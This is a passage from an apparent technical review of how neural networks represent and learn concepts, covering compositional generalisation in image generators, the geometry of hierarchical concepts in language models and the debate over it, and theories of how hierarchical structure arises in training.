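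Park and colleagues ran two tests on faces, each with up to 2 million gradient steps. In one, the model trained on images of smiling men, unsmiling men and unsmiling women, and had to generate smiling women. Its images first moved towards unsmiling women and then turned towards smiling women. The paper's main text calls this successful generalisation, but the appendix reports that the model had not fully generalised by the end of training. It is safer to conclude only that the turn also occurs with photographs.

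The other test held out women wearing hats. Ordinary prompts did not solve it within the 2 million training steps, and the images ended up close to women without hats. Interventions on the model's representations produced women with hats, with accuracy starting to rise after about 500,000 steps. This is the study's clearest example of a hidden capability, because ordinary prompts still failed after continued training. The result leaves open whether they would ever succeed, and how many steps that would take.

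### A simplified theory

In *Swing-By Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2024) replaced image generation with a problem they could analyse mathematically. If an image generator works perfectly, a classifier will read the same concept values off the image that the experimenter gave the generator. The researchers therefore studied networks that learn to copy a vector.

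With two concepts, the training vectors form one cluster around (μ₁, 0) and another around (0, μ₂). The network must then copy the unseen combination (μ₁, μ₂), which corresponds to the small blue circle. A cluster's distance from zero, μ, represents the strength of the concept signal, and its spread, σ, represents the variety of the examples.

For a network with one layer and very small initial weights, the output for concept k on the test vector after training time t is approximately

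μₖ(1 − e^(−aₖt)), where aₖ = σₖ² + μₖ²/s

and s is the number of concepts. Take signals of 1 and 2 and a spread of 0.05 for both. The rates aₖ are then about 0.5 and 2, so the weaker concept reaches 90% of its target at t = 4.6 and the stronger one at t = 1.15. This agrees with the finding that models learn concepts with stronger signals first. More varied examples also speed up learning, and enough variety can reverse the order.

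In this formula, each concept moves steadily towards its target, but with two layers, the concepts can interfere with each other. Yang and colleagues analyse a network that multiplies its input by a matrix W = UUᵀ, where U contains the weights that training adjusts. The diagonal entries of W copy each concept to itself and should end up at 1. The other entries mix one concept into another and should end up at 0. Early in training, all the entries tend to grow.

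For example, suppose the test vector is (2, 1), the entry that copies the weaker concept has reached 0.1, and the leak from the stronger concept has reached 0.2. The output for the weaker concept is 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.5, where the correct value is 1. But on the training vector (2, 0), the same leak produces an output of 0.4 where the correct value is 0, so training removes the leak. If the copying entry is still 0.1 by then, the output on the test vector drops to 0.1 and rises again only when that entry grows. Test error therefore falls, rises and falls again, while training error keeps falling.

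Yang and colleagues call this movement towards the right answer, away from it and back again swing-by dynamics. It occurs only if the leak starts positive, and in their experiments it was strongest when the vectors had few dimensions. In 64 dimensions, progress only slowed for a while. More than two concepts can produce several rises and falls. The theory also allows for networks that never succeed, because interference can suppress a concept's entry before it has grown.

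The researchers then trained a diffusion model on the same three classes of circles. Its error on small blue circles fell, rose and fell again, as the theory predicted. This is good evidence for the theory, because earlier studies had not reported this pattern. However, the theory covers only ordinary inputs and does not explain why interventions succeed earlier than ordinary prompts.

### What the setup assumes

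The definition of concept space requires a factorised distribution, so the attributes must be independent. Okawa and colleagues' learning formula also treats learning each ability as an independent event. Their concept distance counts every attribute equally, as one step, which they describe as only a starting assumption.

Each image also contains only one object, which avoids the binding problem. *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction in later experiments.

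The conditioning also helps the model, because it already divides the image into the concepts the researchers want it to learn. Okawa and colleagues chose lists of values over sentences because a text model might fail to separate the concepts. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, tested how much this matters on similar images of shapes. With exact values for every concept, a diffusion model learned all the held-out combinations. When they randomly omitted each value 10% of the time during training, generalisation typically failed, even though the test prompts were complete. Replacing exact values with two-way labels, as the word "red" replaces an exact shade, made the results less stable, and combining the omissions with two-way labels gave the worst results.

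Farid and colleagues also found that success depends on the type of generator. MaskGIT, which builds an image by choosing codes from a fixed list, did much worse on held-out combinations than models that predict continuous values. The results on shapes therefore may not hold for every image generator, even when the concepts stay the same.

Finally, Park and colleagues assume that concepts correspond to directions in a vector space. As a partial check, they examined CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. Its representations of red and yellow bananas and strawberries, on black and white backgrounds, lay roughly at the corners of a cube, with one direction each for fruit, colour and background. These attributes, too, can vary separately.

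Park and colleagues acknowledge that their setup is "rather simple" and that real-world concepts are "often hierarchical" or relational. Yang and colleagues argue that the learning patterns come from how the data are organised, not from the particular concepts involved. If so, replacing colour with another independent attribute should make little difference, but nesting the concepts or adding a second object would change the organisation that the results depend on.

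## How language models encode that one concept is a kind of another

Nested concepts cannot vary independently, so a theory of how networks represent them needs a different starting point from the size-and-colour experiments. The most detailed proposal comes from a different group, Kiho Park and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They argue that a language model represents a child concept as its parent's vector plus an extra vector at a right angle to it. Critics replied that random lists of words produce similar right angles.

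### Choosing a space in which angles mean something

Under the softmax formula, the logarithm of the ratio of two words' probabilities is the difference between their scores, which are inner products of the context vector λ(x) with their unembedding vectors:

log [P(y₁ | x) / P(y₀ | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)).

This formula does not determine the angles between word vectors. Suppose someone doubles the first entry of every unembedding vector and halves the first entry of every context vector. The scores and the model's predictions stay the same. But the unembedding vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were at a right angle, become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not. A claim about right angles therefore means little until someone specifies how to scale the space.

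Park and colleagues choose a scaling known as whitening:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]).

E[γ] is the average unembedding vector of the vocabulary, and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix, which describes how widely the vectors spread in each direction. Subtracting the average centres the vectors at zero. Multiplying by Cov(γ)^(−1/2) then shrinks the directions with wide spread and stretches those with narrow spread, so that the spread is equal in all directions. The context vectors get the inverse scaling, so the model's predictions do not change.

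This choice comes from the researchers' earlier work on pairs such as male and female or English and French. A speaker can change the sex of the person in a sentence without changing the language, and the researchers wanted an inner product that puts concepts that can vary independently at right angles. They call it the causal inner product and estimate it by whitening. The result for hierarchies depends on this step. When they centred Gemma's vectors without whitening them, the right angles between parents and children disappeared.

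### Concepts as vectors with a length

In this theory, each concept has a set of words. "Mammal" is a child of "animal" because every word in the set for "mammal", such as "dog" or "cat", is also in the set for "animal". A direction represents "animal" if adding it to the context vector makes an animal word more likely without affecting concepts that can vary independently of "animal", such as the language of the text, or the choice between different kinds of animal.

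The central premise is that adding the "animal" direction must not change the relative probabilities of different kinds of animal. If it made "dog" more likely relative to "eagle", the direction would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

This premise runs from parent to child. The theory does not assume that changing bird to fish leaves the probability of "animal" unchanged, and that claim need not be exactly true. Suppose the only possible words are the names of a bird, a fish and a plant, and the exponentials of their scores are 1, 1 and 2. The probability of an animal is then 2/4, or 50%. Adding a vector that halves the bird's value and doubles the fish's gives 0.5, 2 and 2, so the probability of an animal rises to 2.5/4.5, or 56%.

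The central premise has a strong consequence for individual words. Adding a direction v to the context changes the log-odds of "cat" against "dog" by v·(g(cat) − g(dog)). For the "animal" direction this change must be zero, so "cat" and "dog" have the same inner product with it, as do all other animal words. By the same reasoning, all non-animal words share a single value, and moving the origin of the space can make that value zero. Park and colleagues use the gap between the two values to set the length of the concept's vector, ℓ_w, so that

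ℓ_w·g(y) = ‖ℓ_w‖² if the word y belongs to the concept w, and 0 if it does not.

Under this rule, a cat is exactly as much an animal as a dog is. The researchers expect training to produce this only approximately, with the values clustering closely around these two points.

When concepts have a length as well as a direction, they can be meaningfully subtracted from one another, and a set of alternatives forms a polytope, a shape with flat sides. The vectors for mammal, bird and reptile are the corners of a triangle, and adding fish makes a tetrahedron. If the model can make three alternatives more or less likely in any proportion, their vectors cannot lie on a line, because moving along the line to make reptiles more likely would also change the odds between mammals and birds.

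### Why the step from parent to child is at a right angle

Consider the vector ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal, the step from the parent to the child. Its inner product with a non-animal word is 0 − 0 = 0. It has one value for all mammals and a lower value for all other animals. Adding it to a context therefore shifts the odds between mammals and other animals, and leaves the odds within each of those groups unchanged. This makes it a direction for "mammal rather than some other animal", which is a choice between kinds of animal. The "animal" vector must leave this choice alone, and under the causal inner product that requires a right angle:

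ℓ_animal·(ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0.

By similar reasoning, the difference between two children, such as bird and mammal, is at a right angle to their parent, animal, and to the difference between animal and plant. Successive steps down a hierarchy, such as organism to animal and animal to mammal, are also at right angles to each other.

The proof assumes that every concept has an exact vector, that the concepts' word sets are strictly nested, and that the inner product makes two concepts' vectors perpendicular whenever one concept has no influence on the other. The rest of the proof follows from the premise that adding a parent's vector leaves the odds between its children unchanged.

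Three dimensions are enough to show the angles. Take the vectors

- animal = (2, 0, 0)
- mammal = (2, 1, 0)
- bird = (2, −1/2, √3/2)
- reptile = (2, −1/2, −√3/2).

The step from animal to mammal is (0, 1, 0), which is at a right angle to the animal vector because their inner product is 0. The step from mammal to bird, (0, −3/2, √3/2), is also at a right angle to the animal vector. The three children form an equilateral triangle, and the animal vector points at its centre. By Pythagoras, the squared length of each child vector is the squared length of the animal vector plus that of the step from animal to the child, or 4 + 1 = 5.

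The vectors for animal and mammal point in similar directions, with a cosine of 4/(2√5) ≈ 0.89. The cosine for mammal and bird is 3.5/5 = 0.7, because both contain the animal vector. Park and colleagues suggest that this overlap could make the concepts hard for sparse autoencoders to separate, and that a dictionary of steps between concepts might work better than one of whole concepts.

These numbers satisfy the theorem about angles but not the exact rule for words. The three child vectors add up to (6, 0, 0), which is three times the animal vector, so a word's inner products with the children must add up to three times its inner product with animal. Under the rule, a bird word has inner products 0, 5 and 0 with mammal, bird and reptile, which add up to 5, but three times its inner product with animal is 12. A fourth dimension can remove the conflict, and so can a larger triangle, with corners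 2.83 units from the animal vector instead of 1. In the larger triangle, the inner product of mammal and bird is 4 − 4 = 0, so the siblings are no longer similar, but every right angle in the theorem remains. The right angles therefore do not determine how similar siblings are, which matters for testing the theory.

### The test on Gemma and LLaMA-3

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B, with largely similar results. Gemma-2B has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, each with an unembedding vector of 2,048 entries. The researchers took their hierarchy from WordNet, a hand-built database of English words that records which concepts are kinds of others. Each concept's word list included the words for everything below it in WordNet, along with plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. The researchers kept only concepts with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which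 left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts.

A form of linear discriminant analysis estimates each concept's vector by finding a direction along which the concept's words are close together and far from other words. The direction is proportional to Cov(g_w)⁻¹E[g_w], where E[g_w] is the average whitened vector of the concept's words and Cov(g_w) measures how those vectors spread. The covariance estimate needs some smoothing because the space has far more dimensions than most concepts have words. The vector's length is the average inner product of the words' whitened vectors with this direction.

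The researchers fitted each concept's vector to 70% of the concept's words and tested it on the other 30%. The inner product of the concept's vector and a word's unembedding vector, divided by the squared length of the concept's vector, should be 1 for words that belong to the concept and 0 for others. For most concepts, the held-out words came out close to 1 on average and random words close to 0. As a baseline, the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors so that each word received another word's vector. The held-out words then came out close to 0, as expected if the fitted direction had nothing to generalise from.

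They also added the direction that contrasts two parent concepts to the context vector and measured the change in log-odds. This should change the odds between the parents without changing the odds between two children of the same parent.

| Direction added | Change between the two parents | Pair of children | Change between the children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal and reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
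| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal and food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete and player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages fit the theory well, but the standard deviations across word pairs (the figures after the ± signs) show that the exact rule does not hold for individual words. A shift of 1.22 in log-odds multiplies or divides the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile by about 3.4.

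This test is also weaker than it looks. In the final layer, adding a direction changes the log-odds between two words by the inner product of that direction with the difference between their word vectors. This is true in any context and involves no further computation by the model. The researchers also fitted these directions to the full word lists, using a method that deliberately kept all animals close together along the "animal" direction, so a small change between mammals and reptiles partly reflects how the directions were fitted.

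### Random lists of words also give right angles

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) reported similar results from random data in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. Groups of unrelated words formed polytopes, and both random concepts and opposites showed the predicted right angles. In the abstract, they call the original results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

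Part of their explanation is whitening. If many word vectors lean in the same direction, the vocabulary varies widely along that direction, and whitening shrinks it. This removes much of what the words share and brings their vectors closer to perpendicular. In a space with at least as many dimensions as words, whitening would make almost all the vectors perpendicular to one another.

Gemma has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so its word vectors cannot all be perpendicular. But two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. The cosine between them averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n in n dimensions. For n = 2,048, the standard deviation is about 0.022, so nearly all random pairs are within four degrees of a right angle.

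Perpendicular word vectors produce the parent-child result for any nested lists, including lists with no meaning. Park and colleagues give the example of a "child" made up of dog, sandwich and running, and a "parent" that adds France, scientist and diamond. Suppose that the six words have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and that each group's vector is the average of its members:

- child = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0)
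- parent = (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6).

The inner product of child and parent is 3 × 1/18 = 1/6, and the squared length of the parent is 6 × 1/36 = 1/6. So the inner product of the parent with the step from parent to child is 1/6 − 1/6 = 0. The right angle comes entirely from the child's words also being in the parent's list, so the things those words name, such as a sandwich and a dog, don't have to resemble each other.

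Polytopes are even easier to obtain, since any three points that are not on one line form a triangle, and four random points in 2,048 dimensions almost certainly form a tetrahedron. The theory makes a stronger prediction, that the words of each category gather at its corner. But the plots of these corners also used vectors fitted to the full word lists, and a flexible enough fit can gather random words too. The test on unseen words is better evidence, because those words landed near 1 for real concepts and near 0 for shuffled ones.

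### What the controls rule out

Park agreed in an online reply that the first version of the paper had too few baselines, and pointed to new ones in a revised version. He also disputed a plot that seemed to show sadness at a right angle to the difference between sadness and joy. According to Park, the plot used the vector for all emotions instead of one for joy. When he estimated a vector for joy from the critics' word list, the cosine between sadness and the difference was 0.68, whereas a right angle would give 0.

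Park found a cosine of 0.22 between the directions for sadness and joy. This is ten times the standard deviation for random directions, so the two are related. A small positive value makes sense if sadness and joy are both kinds of emotion, although the critics expected opposites to point in opposite directions.

The revised paper compares several versions of the test, and they are not equally informative.

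| Test | Real word vectors | Control | What the control rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen words on a concept's vector | Near 1 | Near 0 when shuffled | That any list of words gives a direction that extends to new words |
| Cosine of parent and step to child, all words | Near 0 | Near 0 when shuffled | Nothing, as random words pass too |
| The same, with a random concept as parent | Near 0 for the true parent | Far from 0 | That any two concept vectors would pass |
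| The same, with 70% of words drawn separately for each concept | Near 0 | About −0.2 when shuffled | That shared words are the whole explanation |
| Cosine of siblings | Higher than for distant concepts | Near 0 when shuffled | That all concepts are simply perpendicular |

The random-parent control is weaker evidence than it seems. If two unrelated vectors of equal length are perpendicular, the cosine between one of them and their difference is −0.71 or 0.71, depending on the order of subtraction. The control would therefore give a nonzero result even in a high-dimensional space full of unrelated directions. It shows that a child's vector must contain the right amount of its parent's vector to give zero, but sharing words is enough to produce that overlap.

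Drawing 70% of the words separately for each concept means the lists are no longer nested, because the child's sample includes some words missing from the parent's. If the vectors are perpendicular and the child contains a third of its parent's words, the expected cosine is about −0.19, close to the −0.2 that Park and colleagues mention for shuffled vectors. The cosine for real vectors stayed close to 0, probably because real animal words have something in common, so different samples of them give nearly the same "animal" vector.

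That common element is real structure, but it does not fully confirm the theory. If each concept's vector is close to the average of its words' vectors, a parent's vector is roughly a weighted average of its children's. The differences between the children's vectors and the parent's then roughly cancel out, so their inner products with the parent's vector average about zero however the children are arranged. The right angles add evidence only to the extent that each individual inner product is also close to zero, which would mean that the model represents no kind of animal as much more of an animal than the rest.

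Similarity between siblings is better evidence of a hierarchy in the model. The word lists for mammal and bird don't overlap, so shared words can't make their vectors similar. In the real data, concepts close together in WordNet had more similar vectors, and shuffling the words removed the similarity between siblings. Shuffled words produce the larger triangle from the three-dimensional example, in which siblings are perpendicular, while real words produce something closer to the small one.

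Both sides are therefore partly right. The objection shows that right angles or polytope shapes alone are not evidence that a model has learned a hierarchy, but it does not explain why unseen words fall where they should or why siblings resemble each other. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) similarly argues that the hierarchical geometry is real but need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions.

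### Longer names and earlier layers

The whitening method works only on the final layer and only for single-token words, so it cannot handle "Babe Ruth" or the layers in which a model identifies Babe Ruth as a baseball player. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for these cases, called linear hierarchical encoding.

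Given the text "Osaka is part of", they take the representation s of "Osaka" at one layer and the representation o of the answer, "Japan", at another. Between the two, the model carries out a complicated computation, which they approximate with a linear map:

o ≈ Ws + b.

The matrix W describes how much each entry of o changes when each entry of s changes slightly, averaged over examples. To find a direction for "part of Japan", the researchers invert the map by computing W†(o − b), where W† is an approximate inverse of W that keeps only its strongest directions. They then average the results and scale to length one. The method adapts an earlier one for factual relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. It adds a separate map for each level of the hierarchy, such as one from city to country and another from country to region.

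The researchers built hierarchies of locations, research topics, people, organisations and organisms. To make sure that the model had the relevant knowledge, they kept only examples it answered correctly in a multiple-choice test. They trained and tested on separate branches of each hierarchy. For locations, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

For each unseen example, the method predicts the parent whose direction has the largest inner product with the child's representation. The researchers also tried to change the model's answer by subtracting the true parent's direction and adding another parent's direction at every layer. With "Paris is part of", for instance, they might replace the direction for "part of France" with the one for "part of Germany" and count a success if Germany became more probable than France. They compared the method with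 a support vector machine, a standard classifier, trained directly on the representations. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were as follows.

| Domain | Correct parent, linear hierarchical encoding | Correct parent, classifier | Answers changed, linear hierarchical encoding | Answers changed, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68% | 55% | 67% | 58% |
| Research topics | 52% | 36% | 35% | 20% |
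| People | 89% | 63% | 65% | 32% |
| Organisations | 93% | 72% | 57% | 35% |
| Organisms | 72% | 55% | 57% | 28% |

The classifier did worse in every domain, even though it was trained on some of the test examples. This overlap was necessary because the classifier cannot predict a label missing from its training data. The advantage of linear hierarchical encoding suggests that following the model's own computation gives better directions than fitting a boundary between groups.

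Sakata and colleagues also compared Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B on examples that all four answered correctly. The directions identified the correct parent 53 to 98% of the time, but intervening on them changed the models' answers much less consistently. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the correct parent 80% of the time and changed the answer only 12% of the time. For research topics, they changed at most 19% of answers in any model. As with probes for simple attributes, a direction that identifies a parent does not necessarily control what the model says about it. The researchers chose settings for each model that gave high scores, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

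The intervention gave uneven control over the model. It made the model place the Indian city of Silvassa in Japan and treat the baseball player Hank Aaron as a soccer player, but when the researchers tried to make LeBron James a tennis player, the model still treated him as a basketball player.

The errors also show that the method can predict a concept's parents without recovering a consistent hierarchy. For Leping, a city in China, it predicted India at the country level and Eastern Asia at the level above, although India is not in Eastern Asia. It correctly placed dolphins among the cetaceans (whales and their relatives), but then placed them among fish. Because each level has its own map, predictions at different levels can be inconsistent, and a high average score does not establish that a broader concept follows from a narrower one. The domains also mix several types of hierarchy, and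 only some of the examples concern one kind falling under another. Osaka, for instance, is a part of Japan, and Lionel Messi is an individual footballer.

The hierarchical information occupied about 150 to 250 dimensions, in representations with roughly 3,000 to 5,000. To test whether different domains share these dimensions, Sakata and colleagues compared the learned maps and tried transferring them across domains. They concluded that each domain tends to have its own subspace, but that concepts are arranged in highly similar ways within these subspaces. A direction for "part of Asia" is therefore not a general "is the child of" direction, and finding how a model represents places does not by itself locate its representation of animals.

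This evidence strengthens the case that linear methods can recover hierarchies, because it covers longer names, earlier layers and branches left out of training. The method does not test for right angles, so it does not settle the dispute about them.

### Trees in curved space

Researchers have also designed representations specifically for trees. Many use hyperbolic space, a curved space that has much more room far from the centre than flat space does. A tree needs that room because the number of concepts can grow quickly with depth. If every concept has two children, there are 1,024 concepts ten levels below the root. Suppose we space them evenly around a circle with a radius of 10. In a flat plane, the circumference is 2π × 10 ≈ 63, which leaves a gap along the circle of only 0.06 between neighbours. In a standard hyperbolic plane, the circumference is 2π sinh(10) ≈ 69,200, which leaves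 a gap of about 68. Each extra unit of radius multiplies the hyperbolic circumference by about 2.72, enough to keep up with the number of concepts, which doubles at each level.

Park and colleagues cite Nickel and Kiela's Poincaré embeddings (2017) as an example of this approach. These embeddings use a model of hyperbolic space that fits inside a ball of radius 1. Distances grow rapidly towards the edge. A point halfway to the edge is ln(1.5/0.5) ≈ 1.1 units from the centre, a point 90% of the way is 2.9 units away, and a point 99% of the way is 5.3 units away. Broad concepts can sit near the centre, with narrower ones further out, where there is space to separate many branches.

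*The Geometry of Meaning* (2025), whose subtitle describes its representations of hierarchies as "perfect", places concepts in spacetime instead. Events in spacetime have an order, because an event can influence only those later events that light from it could reach. With one dimension of space and light travelling one unit per unit of time, an event can influence a later one if the difference in their times is at least as large as the difference in their positions. Suppose animal is at (0, 0), bird at (1, 0.5), fish at (1, −0.5) and robin at (2, 1.2), with time as the first number. Animal can influence all three others and bird can influence robin, but fish can influence neither bird nor robin. If one event can influence a second, and the second a third, then the first can influence the third. Inclusion between concepts works the same way, since robins must be animals if robins are birds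 and birds are animals. The ordinary distance between two points doesn't show which concept includes the other, because it is the same in both directions.

These constructions show that trees fit well into such spaces, but they are not evidence about language models. The designers of these constructions choose the space and fit the positions to a known hierarchy, whereas a language model learns from text and scores words with inner products in flat space.

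A flat space with many dimensions can also represent a tree accurately. One way is to give each link in the tree its own unit vector, perpendicular to all the others, and place each concept at the sum of the vectors for the links between it and the root. The squared distance between two concepts is then the number of links between them. This requires one dimension per link, and hyperbolic space can need far fewer. But the difference matters less for a model with thousands of dimensions, especially if nearly perpendicular directions are good enough.

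To show that a language model uses curved space, researchers would have to find that a curved geometry predicts the model's representations of unseen words better than an equally flexible flat geometry. They would also have to find that moving representations along the curves changes the model's output as predicted. Park and colleagues report finding no connection to hyperbolic geometry in the models they studied, but their paper describes no test designed to look for one. They leave open whether hyperbolic space could give language models more efficient representations.

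## Why hierarchical geometry arises in training

The similarity between Gemma's vectors for mammals and birds must come from training, since no one programmed it. Researchers have traced hierarchical structure to the properties that things share, to the words that appear near each other in text, and to rules that build large patterns out of small ones. In each explanation, a network learns strong statistical regularities before weak ones. But the explanations concern different kinds of hierarchy, so they lead to different predictions about what a network should learn first.

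### Broad distinctions before narrow ones

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a network that receives an item, such as a canary, and learns to predict its properties, such as being able to fly. The network multiplies its input by one matrix of weights and then the result by another. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the second one changes the course of learning, and the equations that describe learning remain simple enough to solve exactly.

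Their example uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. A version with seven properties can be worked out by hand.

| | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A singular value decomposition breaks such a table into patterns called modes. Each mode pairs a contrast among the items with a contrast among the properties, and its singular value s measures the pattern's strength. Here the singular values can be calculated from the number of properties the items share. Each item has three properties, and it shares two of them with the other member of its kingdom and one with each item in the other kingdom. For animals against plants, the canary's overlaps with the animals, including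 itself, minus its overlaps with the plants equal 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. The singular value is the square root of this sum, so s = √3 ≈ 1.73. For canary against salmon, the sum is 3 − 2 = 1, so s = 1, and oak against rose gives the same value. The remaining mode treats all four items alike and has s = √7 ≈ 2.65.

Let a be the strength with which the network has learned a mode. This strength is the product of a weight in one layer and a weight in the other, and each weight grows in proportion to the other one. If both start small and equal, a follows

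τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ is a constant set by the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because a is small, then fast, then slow again as a approaches s. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀),

where a₀ is the starting strength. To get from a small value ε to within ε of s takes a time of about

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε).

With ε = 0.001, the network takes 3.0τ to learn the mode common to all items, 4.3τ to tell animals from plants and 6.9τ to tell a canary from a salmon. In a network with only one layer, the learning times lack the factor 1/s, so they are all about the same, at 7.9τ, 7.5τ and 6.9τ.

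An item's representation in the middle layer contains only the modes learned so far. The four items therefore start out almost indistinguishable, then divide into animals and plants, and later into individual kinds, a sequence known as progressive differentiation. An earlier simulation with a nonlinear network had produced the same sequence, separating animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. To check that the sequence does not depend on a hand-picked table, Saxe and colleagues also analysed data in which properties pass down a family tree with a small chance of changing on each branch. Broader distinctions again had larger singular values.

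The theory also predicts temporary mistakes. When the network has learned only the common mode, it predicts 0.25 for "the salmon flies", the average across all four items. After it learns to separate animals from plants, the prediction rises to 0.5, because half of the animals in the table fly. It falls to 0 only when the network learns to tell the salmon from the canary. Although the training data never include a flying salmon, the prediction gets worse for a while because the fastest way to reduce the total error increases the error on this entry.

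The same modes determine how far the network generalises. Suppose it learns that the canary has a new property by adjusting only the weights from the middle layer to that property. When it has learned only the common mode, it extends the property fully to the salmon and the oak. Once it has separated animals from plants, it extends the property fully to the salmon but gives the oak only 0.21. After learning all the modes, it gives the salmon 0.37 and the oak 0.14. Saxe and colleagues compare this narrowing with studies in which children generalise new facts about animals more cautiously as they get older.

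A network can also learn narrower distinctions before broad ones. Saxe and colleagues constructed hierarchies in which neighbouring categories are strongly dissimilar. In these, the intermediate or the narrowest distinctions had the largest singular values, so the network learned them first. They offer this as a possible reason why people often find it easiest to name things at a middle level, such as "bird" rather than "animal" or "robin".

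The theory also covers attributes that cut across the tree, such as male and female. These have their own modes, and when the network learns them depends on their singular values. The same rule therefore applies to attributes and hierarchies in this model. This rule resembles the finding that image generators learn concepts with a stronger signal sooner. The model does not extend to relations. Saxe and colleagues list binding items to roles among the tasks that require nonlinear processing.

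The exact solution assumes small initial weights, uncorrelated inputs and slow learning. A more serious limitation for language models is that the network it describes is trained on a list of each item's properties, while a language model is trained only on text.

### From word counts to geometry

Nava and Wyart, in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from how often words appear near each other. If Pᵢ is the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j appear together within a short stretch of text, they define

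Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)).

The entry is 0 if the words appear together as often as expected by chance and 1 if they do so three times as often. It lies between −2 and 2.

Word2vec, a 2013 method, learns a vector for each word by predicting the words around it. Earlier research had shown that this training approximately recovers the leading eigenvectors of the matrix M. An eigenvector of M assigns one number to each word so that multiplying by M scales all the numbers by the same factor, the eigenvalue. A word's vector consists of its numbers in the leading eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of that eigenvector's eigenvalue. Words therefore spread out more widely in directions with larger eigenvalues.

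The theory's main assumption is that M depends only on distance in the WordNet tree:

Mᵢⱼ = f(distance between i and j),

where the distance is the number of links between the two words, and f is positive and falls as the distance grows. "Bird" is one link from "animal" and two from "fish". To check this, Nava and Wyart counted words in English Wikipedia and sampled 5,000 pairs at each distance from zero to six. The average entry fell roughly exponentially, and they fitted the curve

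f(d) = 1.967·e^(−1.235d).

At a distance of one link this gives 0.572, which means the words appear together 1.8 times as often as they would by chance. At two links it gives 0.166, or 1.2 times as often. The assumption describes averages, and individual pairs of words vary around them.

From this assumption, Nava and Wyart prove two theorems about balanced trees in which every concept above the bottom level has two children. According to one, the eigenvectors can be chosen so that each either gives the same number to all words at the same depth or describes a split at a single concept. An eigenvector that describes a split has opposite numbers on the concept's two branches and zero everywhere else. This follows from the tree's symmetry, because a word outside the two branches is equally far from matching words on either side, so their contributions cancel.

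In the other theorem, the largest eigenvalue belongs to a pattern in which every word has a positive number. Among the main splits, a split at the top of a taller subtree has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of a split at the top of a shorter subtree. The leading directions therefore divide the tree from coarse to fine, which Nava and Wyart call hierarchical splitting geometry. The theorem predicts how far apart the finished vectors lie in each direction but, unlike the account based on shared properties, doesn't predict timing.

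### The organism tree worked through

Take a tree with "organism" at the top, "animal" and "plant" below it, "bird" and "fish" under "animal", and "flower" and "tree" under "plant". The fitted curve gives

f(0) = 1.967, f(1) = 0.572, f(2) = 0.166, f(3) = 0.048 and f(4) = 0.014.

The vector for the split between bird and fish has 1 for "bird", −1 for "fish" and 0 for the other words. Multiplying it by M gives f(0) − f(2) = 1.80 for "bird" and −1.80 for "fish". For "animal" it gives f(1) − f(1) = 0, and the remaining words cancel in the same way. Multiplication by M therefore only scales the vector by 1.80, which is its eigenvalue. The split between flower and tree has the same eigenvalue.

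The split between animals and plants involves six words. Assign x to "animal" and y to "bird" and "fish", with −x for "plant" and −y for "flower" and "tree". "Organism" gets 0. "Animal" is one link from its own children and three from the children of "plant", while "bird" is four links from "flower" and "tree". Multiplying by M turns x and y into

- for "animal": (f(0) − f(2))x + 2(f(1) − f(3))y = 1.801x + 1.047y
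- for "bird": (f(1) − f(3))x + (f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4))y = 0.524x + 2.105y.

For an eigenvector, these must equal λx and λy. Eliminating x and y leaves

(λ − 1.801)(λ − 2.105) = 1.047 × 0.524,

and the larger solution is λ ≈ 2.71. In the corresponding pattern, "bird" and "fish" get 0.87 times the number for "animal". If the tree had stopped at "animal" and "plant", the eigenvalue of this split would have been f(0) − f(2) = 1.80, like that of the finer splits. The lower words raise it because they reinforce the same contrast.

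The full list of eigenvalues is short enough to give.

| Eigenvalue | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 3.47 | All seven words positive |
| 2.71 | Animal, bird and fish against plant, flower and tree |
| 1.80 | Bird against fish |
| 1.80 | Flower against tree |
| 1.73 | The three broader words against the four narrowest |
| 1.20 | Animal, flower and tree against plant, bird and fish |
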